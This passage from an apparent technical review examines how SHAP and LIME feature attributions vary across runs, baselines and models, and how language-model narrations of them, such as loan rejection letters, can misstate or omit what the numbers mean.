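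When a prompt includes no averages, as in Explingo, readers have to guess which houses SHAP used for the comparison. To name the baseline, a narrator needs information about which cases served as background data and whether the software drew the missing values independently or conditionally. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report both choices whenever they publish attributions, and a developer could also put them in the prompt. Without the second, a narrator has no basis for saying whether the 0.4 for the house price means that the model uses the price or only that the price is correlated with income.

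## When the attribution changes from run to run

Even with a fixed baseline, a lender's software can return different reasons for the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of Alice, a loan applicant rejected by a neural network. One SHAP run on her application ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan highest. Another run on the same network and application ranks three different features highest: her savings, checking account and credit history. A narrator could write a letter that accurately reports either list.

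### Where the changes come from

Alice's reasons changed because of random sampling. SHAP software often works from a sample of feature groups and background cases, and another sample gives somewhat different numbers. LIME also generates its altered copies of the input at random. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, describes how a developer can deliberately add random noise to an explanation to protect an applicant's data. The explanation then differs each time the program produces it.

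Exact TreeSHAP removes sampling noise for models made of decision trees by computing values directly from the trees instead of sampling groups of features. It returns the same values on every run as long as the model, the input and the background data stay the same. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran it ten times on the same input and measured a variance of zero. If the lender draws new background cases for each run, the values will still change, because each sample gives a slightly different baseline.

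An attribution can also change a lot when the input changes a little, even if the prediction stays the same. TreeSHAP doesn't prevent this, and such a change isn't always a fault. Suppose a decision tree scores applicants who earn less than €40,000 by their years at the current address, and everyone else by their payment record. An applicant whose income rises from €39,900 to €40,100 might score 485 both before and after. Much of the credit then moves from time at the address to the payment record, which is correct because the model now uses different information.

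Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, measure this sensitivity as

$$\hat L(x_i) = \max_{x_j} \frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j\rVert_2}{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert_2}$$

which is the largest change in the attribution, relative to the change in the input, among inputs $x_j$ close to $x_i$. The decision tree above would get a very high value even with a perfect attribution. For LIME, the measure also picks up sampling noise, since the program draws new copies for each $x_j$.

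Finally, the lender may retrain its model or replace it with another that makes the same decisions. TreeSHAP can't keep the attribution constant here either, because it computes exact values for whichever model the lender is using. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed the SHAP values more than drawing new background cases did on datasets of fewer than 1,000 people, but less on datasets of about 45,000.

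### A near-tie for the main reason

The loan applicant's letter gives income as the main reason because its contribution of −10 is slightly larger than the −9 for missed payments. Suppose that the software estimates both from samples, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 2 points. (The standard error is the typical distance between the result of one run and the value that unlimited sampling would give.) The gap between the two estimates then averages 1 point, with a standard error of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} = 2.83$. Missed payments come out ahead whenever the gap falls below zero:

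$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.354) \approx 0.36$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In about 36% of runs, the applicant would read that missed payments were the main reason. Two separate runs would disagree about the main reason about 46% of the time (2 × 0.36 × 0.64).

Both letters would match their tables and pass a check of rank and sign. But one applicant might look for a better-paid job while the other set up automatic payments, and neither would know how close the ranking was. The signs are much more reliable than the ranking. The attribution for years at address, +4, is two standard errors from zero, so its sign comes out wrong in only about 2% of runs.

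The errors may not be independent. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) point out in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that the errors are independent if the software samples different groups for each feature. Kernel SHAP, a common estimator for any kind of model, gets all the values from one regression, which can make them mildly correlated. If the software also forces the total to −15 on every run, an error that lowers income's value must raise the value of at least one other feature. With three equally noisy features, this gives a correlation of −0.5 between any two errors and raises the chance of a swap to 39%.

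Hwang and colleagues found similar rates on real data. They explained each prediction five times, with 100 background cases per run. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A newer method of choosing background cases reduced this to 32.0%. The dataset's ten features form only 1,024 groups, few enough for the software to try them all, so the differences probably came from the choice of background cases.

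On the German credit data and a diabetes dataset, however, the usual top feature stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs. A lender can't assume its attributions are as unstable as those for Give Me Some Credit, or as stable as those for these two datasets. It also can't rely on the model's confidence to judge how stable an explanation is. Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on Give Me Some Credit the explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more. The researchers suggest that in such cases the contributions can be small and close together, so a slight change reorders them.

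### The cut after the third feature

Narrators often receive only the three or four strongest features. This cutoff is another place where a small numerical change can have a large effect on the text.

Suppose another applicant has the same three contributions plus −3 for existing debts, which brings the score to 482. The lender gives the narrator the top three features, and each estimate again has a standard error of 2. Existing debts (−3) replace years at address (+4) in third place in about 36% of runs, because a shift of just over half a point in each estimate is enough to swap them.

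The applicant then reads one of two quite different letters. In one, a long stay at the same address partly made up for a low income and missed payments, while in the other, everything counted against the applicant. The full table would show both features in either run, with slightly different numbers. If we ignore rarer swaps, the chance that a run gets both the main reason and the third feature right is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41%.

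This instability is easy to miss if an evaluator only measures how far the numbers move. Hwang and colleagues compared the differences between runs with the differences between randomly generated attributions and rankings. When they measured the overall distance between two lists of SHAP values, almost no pair of runs exceeded the random reference. When they compared which features made the top three, 24% to 49% of pairs exceeded it, depending on the dataset. These percentages are for the neural network with the least stable lists and depend on how the researchers constructed the reference, so they are better evidence of how much the choice of measure matters than of how often explanations change.

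### Intervals and tests for rankings

Slack and colleagues introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP that give a 95% credible interval for each contribution to show how uncertain it is. Both treat each output of the predictive model as the fitted linear model's prediction plus a random error, which can be larger for copies far from the original. They then calculate which weights are compatible with the outputs. When they use the same closeness weights as LIME or Kernel SHAP, their central estimates match that method's.

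For the loan, if the errors were normal with a standard error of 2, the intervals would be about −13.9 to −6.1 for income and −12.9 to −5.1 for missed payments. These overlap almost completely, so a developer would have grounds not to let the narrator name a single main reason.

The framework also estimates how many more altered copies the software needs:

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

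$S$ is the number of copies already tried, $s^2$ is the linear model's weighted squared error on them, $\bar\pi$ is their average closeness weight, $W$ is the interval width the user wants, and $z$ depends on the confidence level. Halving the width takes about four times as many copies in total. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 copies at the stricter settings. A lender that used the same number of copies for everyone could therefore give some applicants much less reliable reasons than others.

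To check the intervals, the researchers computed them from 100 copies and counted how often they contained the value obtained from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals contained it 95.5% of the time on data about criminal defendants and 96.9% on German credit data, close to the intended 95%. BayesSHAP's intervals were somewhat too narrow and contained it 87.9% and 89.6% of the time.

But the value from 10,000 copies is only what the same method gives with more sampling. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the intervals shrink to zero while the mismatch between the linear model and the predictive model remains. They estimate this mismatch separately. A LIME weight can therefore have a narrow interval even when the linear model fits the lender's model badly.

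Goldwasser and Hooker later developed tests of the ranking itself, because people often care more about which feature comes first than about its exact value. For two leading features with the same standard error $\sigma$, and no others close behind, their p-value simplifies to

$$p = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

For the estimates −10 and −9, the p-value is 0.72. The lender would need a gap of about 5.5 points to name income as the main reason at the usual 5% level. Applying the test to the whole top three would also show that the fourth feature might belong there.

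If the lender kept sampling until an ordinary test succeeded, the test would succeed too often by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker either use a sequential test that accounts for repeated checks or calculate how many more samples the doubtful pairs need. If the two estimates stayed at −10 and −9, the software would need about 31 times as many samples to confirm their order. This can take a lot of computing time. One run of Hwang and colleagues' experiment on 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

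Even then, the applicant would learn only that income really did matter one point more. Giving both reasons equal weight may be more useful, although the narrator would need instructions on how to word this.

### When another model makes the same decision

These intervals cover sampling noise for a given predictive model. A different model can make the same decision for different reasons, and more sampling will not make the two attributions agree. The model from the previous section that outputs the applicant's income gives a 1 to somebody who is one standard deviation above average on both income and neighbourhood house prices. A model that output the house price instead would also give this person a 1. Interventional SHAP would credit only income for the first model and only the house price for the second, and both attributions would be exact.

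Thackshanaramana's March 2026 study measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. It covered 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. On each, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, repeating this with three random seeds. The comparison included only test cases where all five models predicted the same class, 68.3% on average. With ten pairs of models per case, this made 93,510 comparisons.

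In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, and 8.0% had none in common. The share with a difference rose to 87.6% when one model was tree-based and the other was the logistic regression. According to SHAP, on census income data the tree-based XGBoost model relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. Only the logistic regression's explanation would alert an auditor looking for sex discrimination in the top three features.

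The differences in attributions mostly reflect real differences between the models, not sampling noise. The study used exact TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. Attributions from repeated Kernel SHAP runs on the same model had a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models.

The models were also less alike than the term "prediction-equivalent" suggests. They agreed on the class, but one could have given a 55% probability of default and another 95%. They also disagreed on almost a third of the cases. SHAP depends only on a model's outputs, so two models with the same output for every possible input would get identical SHAP values given the same background data. The study therefore doesn't show that SHAP gives different explanations for models that behave identically.

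Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value doesn't depend on the applicant's other features, but in a tree-based model it can. When trained on the same data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds produced identical feature rankings, whereas XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of only 0.37. But a perfect match suggests that the seed hardly affected XGBoost's training, so the comparison is weak evidence about models whose training involves more randomness. In a separate comparison, 34.4% of neural-network pairs disagreed substantially, even though both models were of the same type. The gap between tree-based and linear models was also much smaller with LIME than with SHAP.

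Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation between the attributions of several models that agree on a case. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when their score was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as these results, so they may work less well on other datasets.

For low-scoring cases, Thackshanaramana suggests human review instead of sending out any single model's explanation. A lender should be careful with this advice, because the applicant wants to know why the model that made the decision decided as it did, and another model's reasons can't make a correct answer false. A low score is better used as a warning against general claims about borrowers, such as that age makes someone a credit risk.

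### A stable text and a wrong attribution

Attributions can also change little from run to run. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts whether patients in intensive care with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model then writes an explanation from the SHAP values, clinical notes and medical reference material. Over 30 repeated runs, resampled SHAP values had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, where 1 means the contributions have the same proportions. The narrations mentioned essentially the same features every time.

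The researchers resampled the SHAP values in one test but kept them fixed in the other, where they regenerated the narrations. The stable mentions show that the language model was consistent given the same evidence. Some of this consistency came from the design, since ordinary code wrote the passages about the main features and their effects and put them into the prompt. To find out how much SHAP noise reaches the text, the researchers would have had to generate a new narration from each resampled attribution. They plan to study this in future work.

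There is still some evidence that the noise mattered little. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the narrations with the resampled values, the features mentioned accounted for 94% of the total size of the important contributions. But they caution that a few large contributions may explain the high cosine similarity. The loan example shows what the measure can miss:

| Income, missed payments, years at address | Main reason | Cosine similarity to −10, −9, +4 |
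|---|---|---|
| −10, −9, +4 | income | 1.000 |
| −9, −10, +4 | missed payments | 0.995 |
| −7, −12, +4 | missed payments | 0.956 |

The main reason can therefore change even when the average is 0.96. NEURON's top features were also less stable when the researchers slightly altered the patient's data. The average overlap between the lists was 0.748, on a scale where two lists of five that differ in one feature score 0.67.

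A lender can make its letters more stable by fixing the random seed, but this doesn't improve them. The software draws the same sample every time, so the applicant always gets the same main reason, even though another seed might have put a different reason first. Averaging the attributions from many runs does reduce the noise, but it takes longer.

Neither step corrects a systematic error. Over many runs, the average squared error of a contribution has two parts:

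$$\text{mean squared error} = (\text{average result} - \text{correct value})^2 + \text{variance between runs}$$

Repeated runs show only the variance. The faulty loan software returns −4 for years at address every time, although the correct value is +4, so its variance is zero and its mean squared error is 64. Software that is right on average but has a standard error of 2 has a mean squared error of 4. A lender that judged the two by consistency would choose the faulty one, whose values also pass the additivity check.

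Hwang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with K-Means, which condenses the background data into a small number of cluster centres. It made SHAP much more consistent from run to run. But on Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of its top-three lists differed from those based on the full training data by more than the random reference. For a decision tree, the figure was 89% with K-Means and 6% with ordinary random samples. The K-Means values may be correct for the baseline that the cluster centres form. But a lender that meant to compare applicants with everyone in its data would instead be comparing them with the cluster centres, however consistent the results were.

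## When SHAP and LIME tell different stories

SHAP and LIME can still give a lender two different explanations of one prediction after the lender has fixed its baseline and removed the sampling noise. A function of a single feature is enough to show why. Let $f(x) = x^2$, take $x = 1$ as the input, and let the background data follow a standard normal distribution.

SHAP measures the distance from the average output, and a lone feature gets all of it:

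$$\phi = f(1) - \mathbb{E}[X^2] = 1 - 1 = 0$$

LIME fits a line near the input. If it gives weight only to very close copies, the line's slope is the derivative, $f'(1) = 2$. A narrator would write that $x$ made no difference to the output if given the SHAP table, and that $x$ strongly raises it if given the LIME table. Each text matches its table, and both tables were computed correctly.

Each number also passes a test that suits it. Replacing $x$ with random values from the background leaves the output at 1 on average, as a contribution of 0 implies. Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.21, close to the 0.2 that a slope of 2 implies. Both numbers fail if an evaluator swaps the tests, because a contribution of 0 would then imply that a small increase in $x$ changes nothing, and a slope of 2 would imply that the random replacements lower the output by 2 on average.

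The two methods can also conflict on a linear model. In the credit model from the section on baselines, an income of €40,000 is €10,000 below average and gets a SHAP value of −10, but LIME's slope is +1 point per €1,000. The applicant would read in a letter based on SHAP that income lowered the score, and in one based on LIME that income raises it. This happens to every applicant with a below-average income. A developer can remove this conflict by multiplying the slope by the applicant's income minus the average, which also gives −10. For $x^2$, the same conversion gives 2 × (1 − 0) = 2, still not 0, because the function is curved.

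### How LIME's settings change its number

The slope of 2 assumes a very narrow fit. If the program draws its copies from the background data and weights them by the formula in the first section, the slope works out as

$$\frac{4}{2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The result is 1.78 for a width of 0.5, 1.33 for a width of 1 and 0.67 for a width of 2. If the program instead draws copies evenly on both sides of $x = 1$, the slope is 2 at any width.

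LIME's default setting changes what its weight means as well as the weight's size. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, points out that LIME by default divides every continuous feature into quartiles and fits its weights to indicators of which quartile a perturbed copy falls in. The input $x = 1$ lies in the top quarter of the normal distribution, which begins at 0.67. The average of $x^2$ is 1.86 in that quarter and 0.71 in the rest, so LIME's weight is about 1.14. Every input in the top quarter gets this weight, so 0.7 and 3 are treated the same.

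| Input | SHAP value | Slope at the input | LIME weight with quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 0 | +2 | +1.14 |
| $x = -1$ | 0 | −2 | +1.14 |

At $x = -1$, a small increase lowers the output, so the slope is negative. LIME's weight with quartile bins is positive because the average output in the bottom quarter is also high. Depending on the method and its settings, a narrator could write that $x$ made no difference, lowers the output, or raises it. A prompt that contains only "LIME: +1.14" doesn't indicate that the number compares one quarter of the data with the rest.

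To compare SHAP and LIME on the same people, Patel turned off LIME's grouping of feature values into quartiles. The LIME weights were then slopes per standard deviation and the SHAP values were differences in probability, so Patel compared each feature's share of the total instead of the raw numbers. The model was a random forest that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Patel rounded people's ages before the model received them, in one version replacing every age under 41 with 29.2, and recomputed the explanations of 120 predictions.

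In all six versions, the SHAP value for age changed by more than repeated runs would explain, but the raw LIME weight did so in only two. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, which makes a real change harder to detect. The order of the features hardly changed under either method, so a letter that gave only the order of the reasons would usually have stayed the same, though one that printed the sizes might have changed. The experiment covers one feature of one model, but it shows that a routine step in data preparation can affect SHAP and LIME differently.

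### Measuring agreement

Since the raw numbers are on different scales, researchers usually compare which features come out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists, 24 of whom thought that the values from different methods were not directly comparable. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the $k$ largest features in two attributions, ignoring signs. Then

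$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : \text{rank}_a(i) = \text{rank}_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : \text{sign}_a(i) = \text{sign}_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

Feature agreement is also known as top-$k$ agreement. A stricter measure, signed rank agreement, counts only features with the same rank and sign.

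Take the applicant with four features and a score of 482, and suppose that LIME returns the weights in the last column:

| Feature | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| income | −10 | −12 |
| missed payments | −9 | −5 |
| years at address | +4 | −6 |
| existing debts | −3 | −2 |

The three largest features are the same in both columns, so feature agreement is 100%. Two of the three have the same sign, so sign agreement is 67%. Only income has the same rank, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 33%. Over all four features, the rank correlation is 0.8, and the two methods order five of the six pairs of features the same way.

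A developer could report any of these numbers for the same two tables. The sign, which feature agreement does not measure, matters most for the applicant, because one letter would present their years at the address as a point in their favour and the other as a point against them.

### How often the methods disagreed, and how people chose

Krishna and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in 2022, before language models were writing the explanations. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Their four datasets were records of 4,937 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,000 German loan applications, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. They used neural networks on all four datasets and also tried logistic regression and tree-based models on the defendant and loan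 data.

The COMPAS data have only seven features, so KernelSHAP could avoid sampling noise by trying all 128 feature groups and returning exact values. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which have twenty features. On the news articles, most pairs had a signed rank agreement below 10% among the top eleven words.

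On the photographs, some methods agreed closely and others hardly at all. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a sign agreement of 92% when both explained the same image segments. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median correlation below 0.5, but the original text gives no such overall figure, and a developer would learn little about a particular pair from a median when the results vary this much.

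LIME and KernelSHAP probably agreed so well on images because both switch the same segments on and off and differ mainly in their weights. On tables, LIME can also define the features differently, for example by splitting a numeric column into quartiles.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and companies conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, participants considered LIME and SHAP the right tools for tabular data.

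Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of fidelity. The first two groups make up the paper's headline figure of 86% (12 of 14) who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do. The sample is small, but the answers are still a reason to be cautious about language models as narrators. Someone who picks the explanation that matches their intuition is selecting for plausibility, and language models also tend to favour what sounds plausible.

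### Finding the source of a conflict

More recently, Sarpong and Commey have recommended that, before favoring one explanation, we trace a disagreement to the choices behind each method, such as its baseline, its definition of an absent feature and how it alters the input. They argue that a disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

For $x^2$, a lender could follow this advice by rerunning LIME with SHAP's treatment of absent features and the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The result would change from 2 to 0, so the settings account for the whole gap. If a gap remained after every setting matched, the lender would have to look for sampling noise or a software fault.

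The principle is a little too strong, though. After the conversion described above, SHAP and LIME agree on every linear model but not on $x^2$. The remaining difference depends on the choice of methods, but it also shows that the model is nonlinear.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. It attributes their disagreement to interactions and correlations between features. Its example includes the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is equally often 1 and −1. Suppose both features equal 1. Learning $X_1$ alone has an effect of 0, because the two values of $X_2$ cancel out. Learning it after all the other features has an effect of 3, which is what a method called PredDiff reports. SHAP divides the interaction equally between the two features and gives $X_1$ 1.5. Among cases with $X_2 = 1$, the term is $3X_1$ and all three answers are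 3.

The *GRANITE* program searches for such splits automatically, in the manner of a decision tree. It minimises the remaining disagreement, which for a region $\Omega$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \Omega}\Bigl[\sum_i \ell\bigl(\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the two attributions computed within the region, and $\ell$ is the absolute or squared value. The regions should be few and easy to describe.

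This could improve some narrations. In the earlier example of a lender that gives 520 points to everyone with a guarantor, SHAP gave a clean payment record +10, although the record did not affect that applicant's score. Among applicants with guarantors, every score is 520, so any of these methods gives the record 0. The narrator could write, "Because you have a guarantor, your payment record did not affect your score." But because the comparison is now only with other applicants who have guarantors, the text no longer explains why the applicant scores 520 when the lender's average is 510.

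Splitting the data this way can't resolve the conflict over $x^2$, which has only one feature and so no interactions or correlations. Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement by how methods treat interactions and correlations, so their definition doesn't cover a conflict between a slope and a difference from the average.

*XALIGN* (2026) describes a visual tool that shows where TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME agree across a feature's range of values. On German credit data, loan length, loan amount and checking account status had similar patterns under the different methods. The researchers advise analysts to investigate regions where the methods disagree before accepting an explanation or acting on a prediction. They list curved decision boundaries, interactions, sparse data and unstable behaviour as possible causes. The tool suits an analyst with time to look at charts, but someone still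 has to decide what the letter will say.

### Equal marks for both kinds of text

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 660 narrations of forecasts for one French household's weekly electricity use. The study varied the forecasting model, the language model, the prompt and the attribution. The narrator received SHAP values for 198 texts, LIME values for 198 and no attribution for 264. Two language models graded every text from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

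SHAP-based and LIME-based texts both averaged 4.28 and did not differ significantly on any of the four criteria. SHAP-based texts scored 4.53 on accuracy, and LIME-based texts scored 4.57. Texts without any attribution averaged 4.24 and did significantly worse only on relevance to experts. The choice of language model affected the scores much more.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME perform equivalently, but they don't report how closely the two methods' attributions agreed, which readers need to know to interpret the result. They cite an earlier review for the view that the methods produce similar output on tabular data. Equal grades would be unsurprising if that was true here, but if the attributions differed, the narrators gave readers different explanations and the graders rated them equally well.

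The grading could not have distinguished these possibilities. For accuracy, graders were instructed to check only whether the text correctly represented the information in the prompt, so "x made no difference" and "x strongly raises the output" could both get a 5 if each matched its own table.

The prompts also made the two kinds of attribution look alike. They described each LIME value as an additive contribution in kilowatt-hours, equal to the slope multiplied by the feature's value. For $x^2$ at $x = 1$, LIME's line is $2x - 1$. In this format, $x$ contributes +2 to a starting value of −1, giving the correct output of 1. But $x^2$ is never negative, so −1 can't be the model's average output. A narrator that treated +2 like a SHAP value would wrongly write that $x$ raised the output by 2 above the average.

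### A narrator with both tables

A developer could also put the SHAP and LIME results in one prompt. The narrator then has to choose one, combine them or report both.

Choosing between SHAP and LIME can work if the developer first decides what the text should explain. When asked which explanation to trust, one participant in the 2022 study said it depended on whether they wanted to compare the case with a baseline or understand the model's behaviour near that case. For $x^2$, the SHAP value correctly explains why the output is no different from the average, and the slope correctly shows what a slightly larger $x$ would do. A letter that explains a refusal needs the comparison with a baseline, while advice on a small improvement needs the local behaviour.

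Letting the narrator choose between the SHAP and LIME tables after it has processed both is risky. If the tables give missed payments opposite signs, the narrator may well pick the table whose sign sounds right and hide a possible fault. A lender could also select whichever table gives less weight to an awkward feature such as age. The resulting text would pass every check against the chosen table.

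The average of 0 and 2 is 1, but the output is neither 1 above its average nor rising at a rate of 1 near the input. The result also depends on the units. If $x$ is a length in metres, the slope is 2 per metre, but in centimetres it is 0.02 per centimetre, so the average drops from 1 to 0.01 although the model hasn't changed. Rescaling the two columns first avoids this but still mixes two different quantities. The credit-risk system that Pratama and Tseng audited averaged SHAP and LIME scores, so even a perfect narrator would have had only this mixture to report. Averaging makes sense only for repeated estimates of the same quantity, such as several KernelSHAP runs with the same background data.

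Explanations can also be combined in words. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) has language models generate a set of explanations, use them to make predictions, and revise how they explain when the predictions are poor. The final text draws on the whole set. Li argues that single numbers can't express for whom and under what conditions a feature matters. For $x^2$, for example, "the output falls until x reaches zero and rises after that" is more informative than 0, 2 or their average.

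Li defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects the true relationship between features and outcomes in the data. But an applicant who is refused a loan needs an explanation of the lender's model, which may have learned a different relationship. An explanation that improves predictions of who repays could be excellent by Li's definition and still give the wrong reason for the refusal.

The remaining option is to report both results. "SHAP and LIME disagree about x" would be accurate but of little use, and it suggests that one of them must be wrong. The narrator should state what each number measures:

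> The output equals the average. Increasing x slightly would raise the output at a rate of about 2 per unit.

An evaluator can confirm both sentences by running the function. For the applicant with €40,000, the same approach gives a better letter than either table alone:

> Your income is €10,000 below the average for all applicants, which lowered your score by 10 points. Each additional €1,000 would add one point.

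"Lowered" and "raises" no longer seem to contradict each other. But the narrator can write this only if the prompt explains the baseline for the SHAP value and the units of the slope. LIME's default quartiles would not support the second sentence. The text also gets longer with every feature, so a developer might include the second number only for features the applicant can change.

Reporting both results is a poor solution when one of them is wrong. If the attribution software has reversed a sign, or LIME's linear approximation fits the model badly, presenting the results as different perspectives treats the error as equal to the correct answer. The developer has to rule out such errors before the narrator starts writing.

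### When the two tables agree

A statement can be false even when both methods support it. Take $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 0$, with the same background data. The output at this input equals the average output, 0, so the SHAP value is 0. The slope is also 0. A narrator with both tables would write with some confidence that $x$ has no effect, yet raising $x$ to 2 would raise the output to 8. Both numbers are correct, but the SHAP value measures the difference from the average output and the slope measures the effect of small changes in $x$, so neither shows whether $x$ matters in general.

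The methods can also share a mistake. LIME, like SHAP, can run the model on unrealistic inputs, as Patel notes, so the model's strange behaviour on those inputs can shift both attributions in the same direction. If the lender's software accidentally explains last month's model, which didn't make the decision, SHAP and LIME may still agree perfectly.

*XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as evidence that a pattern isn't an artefact of one technique, but warns that it doesn't prove the learned relationship correct or causal. This is reasonable when the methods work in different ways. Agreement between KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP on a model made of decision trees is much weaker evidence, because with the same background data both are designed to compute the same values.

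Developers can deliberately produce agreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes this agreement part of a model's training, so that the developer can control how much the methods disagree. The resulting model may be simpler and easier to explain. But because the developer selected it partly for the agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the attributions describe the model correctly.

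## What the prose leaves out, and what readers conclude

The lender's letter to the applicant omits the choice of baseline, the near-tie between the two main reasons and a possible conflict with LIME. An ordinary chart of the attribution also omits some of this. Other omissions, and some additions, come from turning numbers into sentences.

### The loan letter, sentence by sentence

An applicant reads, "Your score is 485, a little below the average of 500." The applicant can't tell whose average this is, which matters because a different comparison group can reverse the sign of a contribution. The narrator also added "a little", since the attribution contains only a gap of 15 points. Those 15 points decided the application if the lender declines everyone below 490.

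A letter tells an applicant, "The main reason is your income, which lowered your score by 10 points." Missed payments lowered it by 9, and another run of the software could reverse the order. The letter prints both numbers, so a careful reader can work out how small the gap is. If the letter followed Van den Bulck and colleagues' rule against printing SHAP values, the applicant would learn only that income was the main reason.

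"Lowered" is a causal verb that suggests the applicant had a higher score until the lender looked at the income. But the 10 points are an average over feature orderings, and replacing this applicant's income with other people's incomes raises the expected score by only 7.

In the sentence "Missed payments were the second reason and lowered it by another 9," the word "another" falsely suggests that missed payments took off 9 more points after income had taken off its 10. In the lender's model, missed payments take off 6 points when income is already known and 12 when it isn't. Only the combined 19 points are right. The sentence would still pass a check of its ranks, signs and numbers.

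*"Your years at your current address raised it by 4 points"* is the most accurate sentence in the letter, because the model adds 4 points whatever order the features are considered in. It still leaves out that the 4 points are relative to the baseline applicants.

The letter never names SHAP, so the applicant can't look up what the numbers mean or suspect that another method might give different ones. It can also omit features. If it is limited to three, it leaves out the fourth contribution to the applicant's score of 482, which is −3 for existing debts. A careful reader can notice the missing 3 points only if the letter prints its numbers, which lead from 500 to 485 instead of 482.

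An added remark about unexpected bills would be the only sentence with no basis in the attribution. It would probably make the −10 more convincing, since people have less reason to question an effect once they have an explanation for it.

### What a bar chart would show

A bar chart of the same attribution avoids some of these problems but not all of them.

| Information | Letter | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|
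| who is in the baseline | missing | usually missing |
| margin between the top two reasons | visible only if the letter prints numbers | visible in the bar lengths |
| variation between runs | missing | missing without error bars |
| name of the method | missing | usually on the axis |
| weaker features | missing | can appear as one combined bar |
| causal verb | added | absent, though readers may supply one |
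| reason for an effect | sometimes added | absent |

Readers can't tell from the chart or the letter whether the attribution describes the model correctly. If the software mistakenly returns −4 for years at address, the chart has a bar pointing in the wrong direction and the letter has a false sentence.

Readers can also draw false causal conclusions from a chart. Many of the business researchers who misinterpreted SHAP and LIME, as described earlier, did so without a narration. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a study in which people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) compared attributions with a placebo explanation and found that the attributions were of marginal use and sometimes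 led to worse decisions. An experiment on narrations therefore needs a comparison group that sees the attribution without the prose. Otherwise, researchers will mistake the attribution's weaknesses for effects of the prose.

### A narrated electricity forecast

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) print a complete narration that shows several of these changes. It comes from the same French household data as their earlier comparison of SHAP-based and LIME-based texts. The XGBoost model forecast consumption of 175.4 kWh for one week in November 2009. SHAP started from a base value of 177.4 kWh and attributed +24.0 to the week of the year, −13.5 to consumption six weeks earlier and −11.8 to consumption in the previous week. Six other features each contributed between −3.2 and +3.4.

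GPT-4o's narration lists these three features in the right order with the right signs and numbers, so it would do well on the usual checks. But it also describes seasonal factors as raising the forecast "slightly". A bar chart would make it obvious that the seasonal contribution is the largest of the nine, nearly twice the size of the next one.

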